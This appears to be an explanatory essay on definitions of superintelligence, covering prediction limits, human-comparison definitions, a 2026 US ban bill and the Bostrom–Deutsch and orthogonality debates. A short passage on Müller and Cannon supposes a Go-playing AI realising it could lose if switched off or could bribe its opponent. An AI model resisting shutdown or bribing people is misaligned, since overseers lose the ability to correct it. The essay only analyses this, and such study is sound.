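# How superintelligence is defined, and whether perfect prediction is a coherent target

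## Two meanings of superintelligence and the terms needed to compare them

Superintelligence is a hypothetical level of intelligence far above that of humans. Most writers now use the word for machines (artificial superintelligence, or ASI), and they define it in two ways. Comparative definitions measure it against human performance, as in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known definition of an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Limit definitions require the best performance any agent could achieve, or no error at all. Under these definitions, a superintelligence is a mind that understands everything there is to understand, or predicts without ever being wrong.

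A machine that outperforms every human can still fall far short of perfect prediction. For example, it could forecast rain better than any living meteorologist and still be wrong one day in ten.

Writers often begin with the comparative meaning and then shift to the limit. Tim Urban's 2015 essay on the site Wait But Why introduces ASI as AI that is "way smarter than any human, across the board". Urban later approvingly quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, who claims that a substantial increase in intelligence makes every hard problem obvious. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because some problems have no solution and sometimes the evidence that would settle a question no longer exists.

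Authors define superintelligence differently. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) consider what to do about data that nobody collected, such as the answers of people who ignore a survey. They call a machine superhuman if it handles this missing data better than people do, and superintelligent if it somehow solves the problem. In *Superintelligent*, a reference entry last edited in 2016, Yudkowsky calls a machine superintelligent if it is far better than all humans, or as good as possible, in every cognitive domain. He adds that such a machine is presumably not all-knowing.

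In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) question the assumption that a superintelligence would have practically unlimited power. They list three reasons people might hold it: humans are unlikely to be near the maximum possible intelligence, AI already outperforms us at some tasks, and the world may be predictable at every level. The first two reasons support only the modest claim that greater-than-human intelligence is possible, and only the third concerns a mind that is never wrong. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the paper also appeared, made this complaint and gave the example of an AI that could imitate ten trillion unusually smart people, each running at a hundred times human speed. Such an AI would be far more capable than us without being omniscient. That seems right, so evidence against omniscience is not, by itself, evidence against superintelligence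 in the comparative sense.

The third reason goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. His 1814 *Essay on probabilities* describes an intellect that knows all the forces in nature and the position of everything at one instant, and is vast enough to analyse those data. For this intellect "nothing would be uncertain and the future, as the past, would be present". The claim rests on determinism, the view that each state of the universe is the effect of the state before it and the cause of the one after. Later writers called the intellect Laplace's demon.

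Laplace wrote that the human mind comes nearest to such an intelligence in astronomy, but that even there it has only a "feeble idea" of it and will always remain "infinitely removed" from it. His example was the famous prediction of when Halley's comet would return. Alexis Clairaut calculated how the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would alter the comet's orbit, and in November 1758 he announced that it would pass closest to the Sun around the middle of April 1759, give or take a month. Laplace gave the predicted date as the beginning of April and considered the prediction verified. The comet made its closest pass on 13 March, about a month before the date Clairaut had announced.

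Laplace held that probability measures what we don't know. In his view, a molecule of air follows a path as certain as a planet's, and the two differ only in our ignorance of them. Anyone who refers to "the best possible prediction" therefore has to say what the predictor knows.

### Superhuman, optimal and perfect prediction

Yudkowsky grades performance at a task from subhuman, through par-human and two degrees of superhuman, to optimal, meaning that nothing could do better. Optimal needs its own grade because some tasks limit performance to a level that people can already reach. In tic-tac-toe, for example, correct play by both sides always ends in a draw, so a competent person plays optimally and a superintelligence cannot beat them.

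Prediction has ceilings too. Take a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, with each flip independent, and a forecaster who knows only this about the flips. The best strategy is to call heads every time, which is right 70% of the time. A player who calls heads on only 70% of flips, hoping to catch some of the tails, is right just 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). A machine that always calls heads predicts better than that player. It is also an optimal predictor, one that does as well as its information and computing resources allow. A perfect predictor, one that always gives the actual outcome in advance and with certainty, would be right on 100% of flips.

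More intelligence does not narrow the gap between 70% and 100%, because the forecaster has nothing further to reason from, but more information might. Laplace's intellect would predict every flip if the world is deterministic, but it is a different forecaster, with data about the thumb, the coin and the air.

Counting right and wrong calls is a crude way to score a forecaster, since it ignores how sure the forecaster was. Log loss is the usual remedy. The forecaster states a probability for each possible outcome, and the score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Lower is better. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, so a forecaster who gave 50% to the outcome loses 1 bit, and one who gave it 25% loses 2. Here is how several fixed forecasts fare on the 70% coin:

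| Stated chance of heads | Loss if heads (bits) | Loss if tails (bits) | Average loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.51 | 1.74 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 3.32 | 1.10 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 6.64 | 2.00 |
| 100% | 0 | infinite | infinite |

If the true chance of heads is p and the forecaster says q, the average loss is −p log₂ q − (1 − p) log₂(1 − q), which is smallest when q equals p. That minimum is the entropy of the coin, the average loss that remains even for a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. It is about 0.88 bits for the 70% coin, exactly 1 bit for a fair coin, and zero for a two-headed coin. A perfect predictor would have zero loss on any of these coins, because it would say 100% heads before each head and 100% tails before each tail. Confidence alone does not achieve this, and the forecaster in the table who always says 99% has more than twice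 the loss of the one who says 70%, despite sounding much more like a perfect predictor.

*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives two reasons for scoring forecasts with logarithms. The first is that log loss removes an incentive to overstate certainty. If a trainer rewards a machine in proportion to the probability it gave to the truth, and a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the machine's average reward is 0.58 for saying 70% but 0.70 for saying 100%. Some other scores also remove this incentive, but only the logarithm also gives the same total whether the forecaster treats several questions as one or takes them separately. For example, two heads in a row have a 49% chance, and the loss for that forecast, 1.03 bits, is the sum of the losses for the two single flips.

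The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement also claims that minds with the same starting information converge on the same predictions as they improve, and that better predictors increasingly concentrate their expectation on the truth. The first claim fits the coin, since good forecasters all end up at 70%. The second holds only until a forecaster's expected log loss falls to the entropy of the coin flip. A forecaster who then moves from 70% to 80% puts more probability on the truth whenever the coin lands heads, but scores worse on average.

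Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance, about 70% happen. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is calibrated but of little use to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Suppose a second forecaster has a barometer, says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and is also calibrated. The first forecaster's log loss averages 0.88 bits a day and the second's averages 0.47. Both may be doing as well as their information allows, but the barometer's extra information makes a lower loss possible.

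### Computability, the halting problem and Kolmogorov complexity

So far the only obstacle has been missing information. But a forecaster can have all the information and still lack any procedure for turning it into an answer.

A family of questions is computable if a single program can answer every question in it correctly and always finish. Whether a whole number is prime is computable, since a program can try every smaller divisor above 1 and then stop. The term is applied to families because any single yes-or-no question is trivially computable. Either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which.

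The best-known family with no such program is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) states that any algorithm that attempts this fails on infinitely many cases, by giving a wrong answer or no answer. Many individual cases are still easy. For example, a program whose only instruction is to repeat itself clearly never stops. Other cases are very hard. A program of a few lines can test the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. A forecaster can read every line of this program, but knowing whether it ever stops would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742.

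Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A record of a million flips that alternates heads, tails, heads, tails has very low complexity, because "print HT 500,000 times" reproduces it. A typical record of a million fair flips has no description much shorter than itself. For a million flips of the 70% coin, the complexity is typically about 880,000 bits, which is a million times the entropy of one flip. No program can compress the part of the record that no forecaster could have predicted. The measure gives "simple" an exact meaning, up to a constant that depends on the programming language. However, it is uncomputable, which means that no single program can return the complexity of every object.

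### What "is it coherent?" can mean

Someone who asks whether perfect prediction is a coherent target may mean any of four questions, and their answers can differ.

The consistency question is whether the idea contradicts itself. A player who wins every game of tic-tac-toe against every opponent is a contradiction, since two such players could not both win against each other. A perfect predictor of the 70% coin is not a contradiction, because some list of outcomes will match the next thousand flips, and a predictor that happened to output that list would make no mistakes. The case is less clear when the prediction can influence the outcome, as when someone hears a forecast of their own behaviour and does the opposite.

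The computability question is whether a program could perform the task. Every program either stops or doesn't, so a complete table of correct answers to the halting problem is a consistent idea, but no program can produce it. No program can predict every sequence perfectly either, because for each program that predicts sequences, there is a sequence it gets wrong at every step.

The physics question is what our universe allows. Listing every possible game of chess is computable, but Claude Shannon estimated that there are around 10¹²⁰ games, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no machine will ever finish the list. Laplace's intellect faces a different problem because it needs exact data about everything at one instant. Heninger and Johnson argue that perfectly precise measurements do not seem possible in our universe. They define a superintelligence as having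 arbitrarily high cognitive ability or arbitrarily large computing resources while still obeying physical law, so it could not make up for an impossible measurement by thinking more.

Finally, the training question is whether developers can use the idea as a goal when they build a system. An unreachable target may do no harm here. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement describes how developers already train AI models to predict by rewarding them according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to the truth. This method works even though no model reaches zero loss. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the product would be a pure predictor, because predicting the physical world well can require designing and running experiments, which takes planning as well as foresight.

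In practice, it is also hard to know when to stop trying to improve a model. A developer whose model averages 0.95 bits on the 70% coin knows that 0.07 bits of improvement remain, because the coin's bias is given. Nobody knows the true probabilities for the next word of a web page, so when a model's loss on text stops falling, the developer cannot tell from the loss alone whether the model has reached the entropy of the text or is missing a pattern that a better model would find.

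## Definitions that compare a machine with people

The oldest well-known definition of superintelligence comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good described a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". This standard mattered to Good because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. A machine that met it could design better machines than any person could, and those machines could design even better ones, so Good expected an "intelligence explosion".

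Definitions of this kind depend on four choices: which people the machine has to beat, at which tasks, by how much, and what time and tools the people get. Good's definition specifies the cleverest individual, every intellectual activity and a wide margin, but doesn't mention time or tools. Later authors have made each of the four more or less demanding. Two people can therefore agree about everything a machine can do but disagree about whether it is superintelligent, because they have chosen differently.

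### Which people, and at which tasks

Bostrom first defined superintelligence, in the 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. He excluded companies and the scientific community because he did not consider them intellects and because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are much worse than one person at some tasks. For example, the scientific community cannot hold a conversation.

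Bostrom's better-known definition, which covers "virtually all domains of interest", comes from the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It doesn't specify whether the machine has to exceed typical people or the best ones. A later chapter refers to the best current human minds, but over many very general domains instead of virtually all. The difference matters when deciding whether a particular machine qualifies, but it hardly affects Bostrom's argument, which is about machines far beyond either standard.

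In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers defines AI+ as artificial intelligence more intelligent than the most intelligent human. He defines AI++, his term for superintelligence, as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Both definitions assume an overall measure of intelligence, and not everyone accepts that one exists.

Comparing whole minds can give a different answer from comparing performance task by task. A machine that practised law, medicine and engineering and spoke forty languages, each at the level of a good professional, would have no human equal overall, even though the best specialists in each field could beat it. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that a machine at expert level across a broad set of tasks, and no higher, would arguably be a form of superintelligence.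 They place it between AGI, which they set at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and ASI, for which they set a much higher bar.

*Levels of AGI* (2024), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades systems task by task against adults who have the relevant skill. For writing English, the comparison includes only adults fluent in English. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of those adults, an "expert" system the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper grades narrow systems separately from general ones, which cover a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A chess program can be superhuman at chess, but only a superhuman general system counts as artificial superintelligence.

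The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Its introduction refers to AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This threshold is close to Good's, and a ban based on it would not cover most AI development.

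A workable definition needs a hedge such as "practically every", "virtually all" or "essentially all". Good's "all" is impossible to satisfy if taken literally, because no machine can far surpass a competent player at tic-tac-toe.

### How large a margin

The top level in *Levels of AGI* requires no minimum margin over people, because percentiles record only rank. A system could therefore move from "virtuoso" to "superhuman" with a very small improvement. Chalmers's mouse comparison, at the other extreme, involves a gap so large that it is hard to say what would count as evidence for it.

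A system could far outperform people and still make errors. Genewein and colleagues state that ASI would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, because physics and the difficulty of some computations would still limit it.

### How much time, and with what tools

In the 2014 book, Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a simulated human brain that runs 10,000 times faster than a biological one and could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform anything that exists today across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person and is vastly smarter, in the way that people are smarter than chimpanzees.

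The speed form outperforms people only when their time is limited, because the simulated brain can't produce anything that a person with enough time could not. Whether the collective form outperforms people similarly depends on how many people it is compared with. A million copies of a good engineer would easily beat one engineer, but it isn't obvious that they would beat a million engineers. Only the quality form would still be superior if people had unlimited time and numbers.

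Genewein and colleagues define an ASI as a system that reliably outperforms, on virtually all tasks, groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and accumulated knowledge of 2010. The system should need no more than about a tenth of the time. For example, 20,000 experts would put in 200,000 person-years, and the machine would have about a year to do better. On tasks where a group is no help, such as writing a sonnet, the standard is what the best individual could do. The report compares these groups to entire specialised research fields or large corporations. It excludes systems such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, because they are superhuman in only one domain.

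Nobody could run this test directly, because it would require experts to work for a decade without knowing anything that happened or was discovered after 2010. A judge would instead have to estimate what such a group could have achieved. That may be manageable in mathematics, where there is a record of problems that whole fields failed to solve for decades, but it is much harder for something like diplomacy.

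The report also considers a "human obsolescence" test, which a machine passes if it performs virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of people. This is a demanding test. Even in chess, people still had something to add years after the best of them had lost to a machine. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Eight years later, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament that allowed people and programs to team up, ahead of grandmasters who had programs of their own.

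Genewein and colleagues decided against using this test as their definition because it is harder to pass, possibly much harder if people can use AI to amplify their own abilities. They also thought the name would be misleading, because even if people could add no thinking to what a machine does, someone would still have to use it to produce things that people find worthwhile.

### The definition in the Sanders–Casar bill

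Definitions matter more once they are part of a law. According to *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review, they can affect how effective and enforceable a legal framework is. In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause other advanced AI. It has not become law.

The summary *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers any system that can "match or exceed" humans at a broad range of cognitive tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The second covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition is much easier to meet than those of Good, Bostrom or the *Statement on Superintelligence*, because a system only has to match humans, a "broad range" may be well under half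 of all tasks, and "human" could mean anyone. Most authors would call such a system AGI.

One objection to this wording is that it covers systems that already exist. In June 2026, Genewein and colleagues described current models as superhuman in many respects, though not yet general enough to count as AGI. The sponsors announced the bill on 3 September, the day OpenAI released its model Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If Astra met that definition, it also met the one in the summary.

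The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September seems to be narrower. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that it defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also refer to AI that exceeds human cognition. On these accounts, matching humans is no longer enough, and "most" has replaced "a broad range". That weakens the objection, though "human" still has no qualifier.

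Del Schlangen, in a November 2026 article for the magazine Reason, reaches the same conclusion from a different part of the bill, which bans any system that shows even one of six "precursor" traits. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors said in their own press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their account the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies have already built. This argument is stronger than the one about human performance because it doesn't depend on a judgement about how good people are.

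Casar has come closest to a reply. Roll Call reported that he said the bill would not pause all AI systems. He also spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. The pause applies only to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. But critics have the large systems in mind, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twice that many operations to train. For large systems, it matters a great deal whether the pause or the ban applies. The pause would end once a new federal department had its staff and rules in place, whereas the ban is permanent. According to the summary, the new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

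In Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, a transcribed news clip, Casar describes superintelligence as AI so powerful that it "goes beyond human capabilities to control it or turn it off". Under that definition, a machine could outperform people at everything and remain legal as long as people could switch it off. The bill's performance test has no such exception, and a court would have to apply the bill's text rather than Casar's description. According to the bill-summary site Congress Docket, an earlier Senate bill, S. 2938 of 2025, lists both long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance in its definition. That definition would probably exclude a system that only answers questions.

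### One machine under each definition

Tally, a hypothetical system, beats any team of people at mathematics and coding. It is about as good as the average professional at law, accounting, translation and other desk work, but worse than most adults at negotiating a contract and at learning an unfamiliar game by playing it.

Its successor, Tally 2, keeps the lead in mathematics and coding. It is also slightly better than the best living person at every other cognitive task where human performance leaves room for improvement.

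| Definition | Tally | Tally 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | No | No, the margin is too small |
| Bostrom (1998) | No | No, the margin is too small |
| Bostrom (2014) | No | Depends on which humans |
| Chalmers's AI+ | Depends on the measure of intelligence | Yes |
| Chalmers's AI++ | No | No |
| Morris and colleagues, top general level | No | Yes |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | No | Depends on what "significantly" means |
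| Genewein and colleagues | No | No, large groups still do better |
| Human obsolescence test | No | No, people still add something |
| Sanders–Casar summary | Yes | Yes |
| Sanders–Casar bill, as Stan describes it | Depends on which humans | Yes |

Under the bill's wording, Tally's status depends on which people it is compared with. The average lawyer knows far more law than the average adult, and accountants and translators have a similar advantage in their own work. Tally therefore beats the average adult in most domains but only matches the average professional. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer could accept the same test results and still disagree about whether Tally meets the bill's definition.

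The other definitions classify Tally 2 differently. It qualifies as superintelligent under *Levels of AGI* but falls far short of the bar set by Genewein and colleagues, although both groups work at Google DeepMind and Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg co-wrote both papers. The two results are consistent because Genewein and colleagues say that their bar resembles the top level of the earlier scale but uses large groups of experts, rather than individual experts, as the comparison.

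### Human performance moves

If people may use their tools, the standard a machine must meet rises whenever those tools improve. A clever person had a slide rule and a library when Good wrote, and has a search engine and an AI assistant today. Genewein and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which people could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then having it do the task.

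The problem arises even if nobody builds anything, because anyone with access to a machine can copy its answers. A machine can therefore at best tie with people who have the same machine and use it sensibly. If it ties with them on nearly everything, it passes the human obsolescence test.

One reply is to limit the technology that the human experts can use. Genewein and colleagues limit it to that of 2010, and argue that ten years would not be enough for the experts to build ASI and then have it do the work. History supports this argument, because researchers who started with 2010 technology, and whose computers kept improving, had produced GPT-3 by 2020, a text-writing model that was nowhere near ASI.

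A frozen bar eventually goes out of date. If ordinary companies in 2040 routinely outperform the experts of 2010 by using newer tools, a machine could clear a bar set in 2010 and count as superintelligent without being better than the people around it. Bostrom seems willing to accept this. *Superintelligence* suggests that humanity's collective intelligence today could count as approaching superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene, when there were far fewer people. The word then describes a comparison with people at a certain date. That is harmless if the author gives the date, but Good, Chalmers and the *Statement on Superintelligence* do not.

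Another option is to compare a new system with existing ones instead of with people. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who opposes the Sanders–Casar bill, recommends wording by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. That wording, quoted in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), would let developers continue to build narrow tools, and systems well below the current frontier in software development, cyber and autonomous capabilities. Developers would have to demonstrate the safety of more capable systems to an independent authority. This comparison is practical because the leading models already exist and can take the same tests as a new one. But the frontier moves too, and comparing machines with each other can't show whether any of them is superintelligent.

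### No agreed list of tasks

Marcus also calls the bill naive about the complexities of benchmarking, and worries that it would let authoritarians "play games with the rules". Even honest examiners could reach different results by choosing different tests. Suppose one examiner divides cognitive work into ten domains, two of which are mathematics and coding. Tally beats the best people in those two, or 20% of the domains. Another examiner collects 100 existing tests, 60 of which involve mathematics or coding because a computer can mark those automatically. Tally beats the best people on those 60, which is "most" of the tests.

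Morris and colleagues favoured a benchmark to which people keep adding tasks, because they thought nobody could list every task a general system should be able to do. This avoids committing to a bad list, but a system's level may change when people add tasks.

Genewein and colleagues use the Legg–Hutter score, a formal measure that averages performance over all computable tasks and gives more weight to simpler ones. If that range is too broad, they suggest limiting it to tasks of current and future human interest. They use the score to show that intelligence can lie on a continuum, in which case an exact threshold for ASI matters less than a large gap between ASI and AGI. They do not calculate the score for any real system.

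That is a good reply for their purpose of studying how AI might develop beyond human level, because a machine that outperformed whole research fields at nearly everything would pass on any sensible list of tasks. The reply helps much less with a machine like Tally, whose result depends on how the examiner counts. Such machines may be common, since the report predicts that real systems' abilities will be uneven compared with people's. A regulator would have to publish its list of tasks, and say which people it had tested on them, before anyone could know whether such a system was legal.

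## Unlimited understanding and the claim that minds fall on one scale

Some definitions of superintelligence are based on how deeply a mind understands rather than on a list of tasks it can do. The best-known example is Bostrom's quality superintelligence, which would understand things that people could not, even with unlimited time and help. The physicist David Deutsch denies that such a mind is possible, because he thinks people can come to understand anything that any mind could.

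### Bostrom's argument from other animals

A chimpanzee could not learn algebra even with more time or the help of a thousand other chimpanzees. Bostrom's argument begins with this kind of gap. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter of his 2014 book, describes a similar comparison between people who have a particular cognitive ability and people who lack it. For example, someone with face blindness may think as quickly and remember as much as anyone else, yet fail to recognise a sister. Some abilities therefore seem to depend on how a brain is organised, and not only on its speed or size. Evolution probably didn't give people every useful ability of this kind, so a machine could have some that no person has.

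In *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, Bostrom (2009) lists better architectures and learning algorithms among the advantages machines could have. He thought these would be harder to predict than gains in speed and memory, but perhaps more important.

The comparison with chimpanzees shows that one mind can be unable to follow another, but not that some minds could be beyond us in the same way, because whatever separates people from chimpanzees might happen only once. Bostrom's claim is also limited to what people can do in practice. According to the reading-group guide, he thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually create the others. A very fast human mind could therefore get results beyond its own ability by building a better mind to find them, though it might not understand them.

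### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computing, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are universal explainers, meaning they can explain anything that has an explanation. He rejects the astrophysicist Martin Rees's suggestion that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if our brains lack only speed and memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries.

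Deutsch gave a fuller version of the argument, with a hardware half and a software half, to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the 2022 episode *David Deutsch*. On hardware, he argued that the brain can run any program that another computer can, limited only by speed and memory, and that technology can raise those limits to match any other being's. Specialised brain parts make no difference. If mathematical insight depended on a region that some people lack, an artificial device could do that region's job by computing the same signals, because the region would only receive and send signals.

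The software half concerns ideas. Deutsch thinks that a mind able to create explanations could understand any idea, however alien. As *Book Review: The Beginning of Infinity* summarises his view, a mind either has this ability or doesn't, and one that has it faces no further limits. When people fail to learn something, Deutsch usually blames their existing ideas or their motivation. His example is an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because he doesn't want to enough to do the work.

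Patel asked whether the roughly one in five American adults who scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, apart from people with brain damage, though they might first have to learn a great deal about the culture that physics belongs to. Patel then pointed out that identical twins who grow up in different families have similar IQ scores, which suggests a difference in hardware. Deutsch replied that the cause could be something researchers haven't measured, such as how adults respond to a child's appearance. This is possible, but he had no evidence for any particular factor. Inherited differences in speed or memory would not refute him, because he thinks technology can remove them, but it would be a bigger problem if people inherited different abilities to explain, since he says this ability doesn't come in degrees.

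### Where the two arguments conflict

Deutsch's argument has three premises: the brain is a universal computer, tools can extend its speed and memory, and the ability to explain is all or nothing. Bostrom could accept the first two but not the third, because a quality superintelligence would be better at understanding for reasons other than extra speed and memory.

Deutsch's remarks about apes show how much depends on the third premise. He told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if somebody made intricate changes to its neurons. On that view, a chimpanzee has the hardware to understand quantum theory but lacks the right program. The hardware half of the argument can't show that no other program could surpass the one people have.

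The theory of computation doesn't supply the missing premise. A universal computer can run any program it is given, but an explainer has to come up with the explanation itself. For example, a 1950s computer with enough memory and time could run a modern chess program, but it could not have invented one.

Commenters in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a LessWrong discussion, raise other problems. One is that human memory is finite, so some theories may be too large for a person to hold in mind. A limit on how much people can remember would then also limit what kinds of thing they can understand. Another is that working something out is different from understanding it. With an endless notebook and endless time, a person could follow the rules for calculating an enormous number and still have no idea what the result meant. If a person and a notebook produce an answer together,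 perhaps only the pair understands it.

The commenter who made this last point conceded that a person could come to understand anything if new hardware became a seamless part of their brain. But the enhanced person might be unable to explain what they now understood to their earlier self. A kindergartner, for example, could learn to manipulate logical symbols but would not know why anyone would want to.

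That concession makes the disagreement much smaller. Deutsch would count the enhanced person as a human who has understood something new, while Bostrom could count the same person as a superintelligence. They could both be right that nobody alive today can understand a certain theory, but that somebody alive today could become able to understand it.

The remaining disagreement is hard to test. Deutsch told Patel that no experiment could disprove his view that all interesting problems are soluble. He defends it by asking anyone who calls a problem insoluble to explain why. That is reasonable, but a commenter in the same discussion observed that people can't think of an idea that is beyond human thought, so they could never offer one as a counterexample. Bostrom's side has a similar difficulty. If a machine produced a theory that nobody could follow after fifty years of study, Deutsch could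 say that people needed more time.

Depth of understanding is therefore a poor criterion for judging whether a particular machine is superintelligent. If people didn't understand a theory, they could check it only by its results, such as correct predictions or the devices it made possible. Those are tests of performance, which the comparative definitions already use.

### Unlimited reach and complete understanding

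Even if Deutsch is right, there may never be a person or machine that understands everything, because "unlimited" describes what a mind can come to understand. A person who counts forever will eventually reach any whole number you name, but will never have counted them all. Similarly, a mind might be able to answer every answerable question eventually without ever having answered them all. The limit definition of superintelligence, as a mind that understands everything there is to understand, requires a time when the mind has answered every such question.

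Patel asked whether a finite supply of matter, and so of computation, would end the growth of knowledge. Deutsch guessed that there is no such limit, but said that his view didn't depend on this because people could still choose how to use the supply. Deutsch's universal explainers might then be able to understand any particular thing but not everything, just as a library with fixed shelf space can hold any book but not every book.

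A mind with unlimited reach could still be wrong. Deutsch holds that new data could overturn even our best explanations, a view that Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* calls "quasi-postmodernism".

Unlimited understanding does not mean perfect prediction either. Deutsch asked Patel to imagine that the laws of physics contain a function f that no program can compute. Physicists could write f(x) in their equations and study its properties, but they could not always work out its value, so their predictions would suffer even though they understood the law. The halting problem is a real example of something a student can easily understand but no program can solve in general.

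### Different meanings of "intelligence"

Bostrom and Deutsch disagree partly about what "smarter" means, and several critics think that Bostrom himself uses the word in more than one sense. In a critique of the 2014 book, James Fodor identifies three meanings that Bostrom gives to "intelligence": the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that people do, a single quantity that measures general mental effectiveness, and skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end.

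Fodor argues that the case for an intelligence explosion needs the first two meanings at once. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every human task would also be better at designing AI. But to show that the machine's intelligence would then grow exponentially, Bostrom treats intelligence as one number, I. He sets its rate of growth equal to the effort and skill applied to improving the machine, divided by the difficulty of improving it. If the machine does this work itself, the effort grows in proportion to I. If the difficulty is constant, dI/dt = kI for some constant k, so I grows exponentially. Fodor objects that a broad collection of separate skills provides no single number to put into the equation.

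This objection is weaker than it looks, because several numbers can grow exponentially together. Suppose a machine has two separate skills, writing software (x) and designing chips (y), and each improves in proportion to the other, so that dx/dt = ky and dy/dt = kx. Their sum then grows exponentially, although neither skill measures intelligence in general. But this growth depends on the skills helping each other. If every skill needs its own kind of improvement, progress could be much slower, and Fodor is right that Bostrom should provide evidence on this point.

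In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Müller and Cannon make a related criticism of the argument that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. They reconstruct the argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. The second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, even making as many paperclips as possible.

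Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the premise about control, it means general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. In the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to achieve a given goal. The conclusion doesn't follow if the meaning changes between the premises.

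Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. A machine with general intelligence could presumably reflect on its goals, as people do, and might give up the paperclips. A machine with only instrumental intelligence might never become dangerous, because a program that plays Go has no reason to consider anything beyond the board. To become a threat, it would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could win by bribing its opponent. They ask why a machine that can think of bribery couldn't also ask whether winning matters, and they call that boundary arbitrary.

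In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) replies that the machine could ask this question and still keep its goal. It needs a standard to decide whether protecting ecosystems is a better goal than making paperclips, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. By that standard, changing goals is usually a mistake. Häggström treats all intelligence as instrumental, including the ability to reason about ethics.

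His reply shows that the ability to reflect on a goal doesn't guarantee a change of goal, and this answers the charge that the argument must use two meanings. The reply is less conclusive if there are objective moral truths that would motivate any sufficiently intelligent mind. Häggström leaves that possibility open, and Müller and Cannon say that anyone who rules it out should give an argument. A better definition of intelligence would not settle this disagreement, which is about ethics and motivation. Comparative definitions require a superintelligence to reason about ethics better than people, but they don't require it to behave in any particular way.

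### Whether intelligence is one quantity

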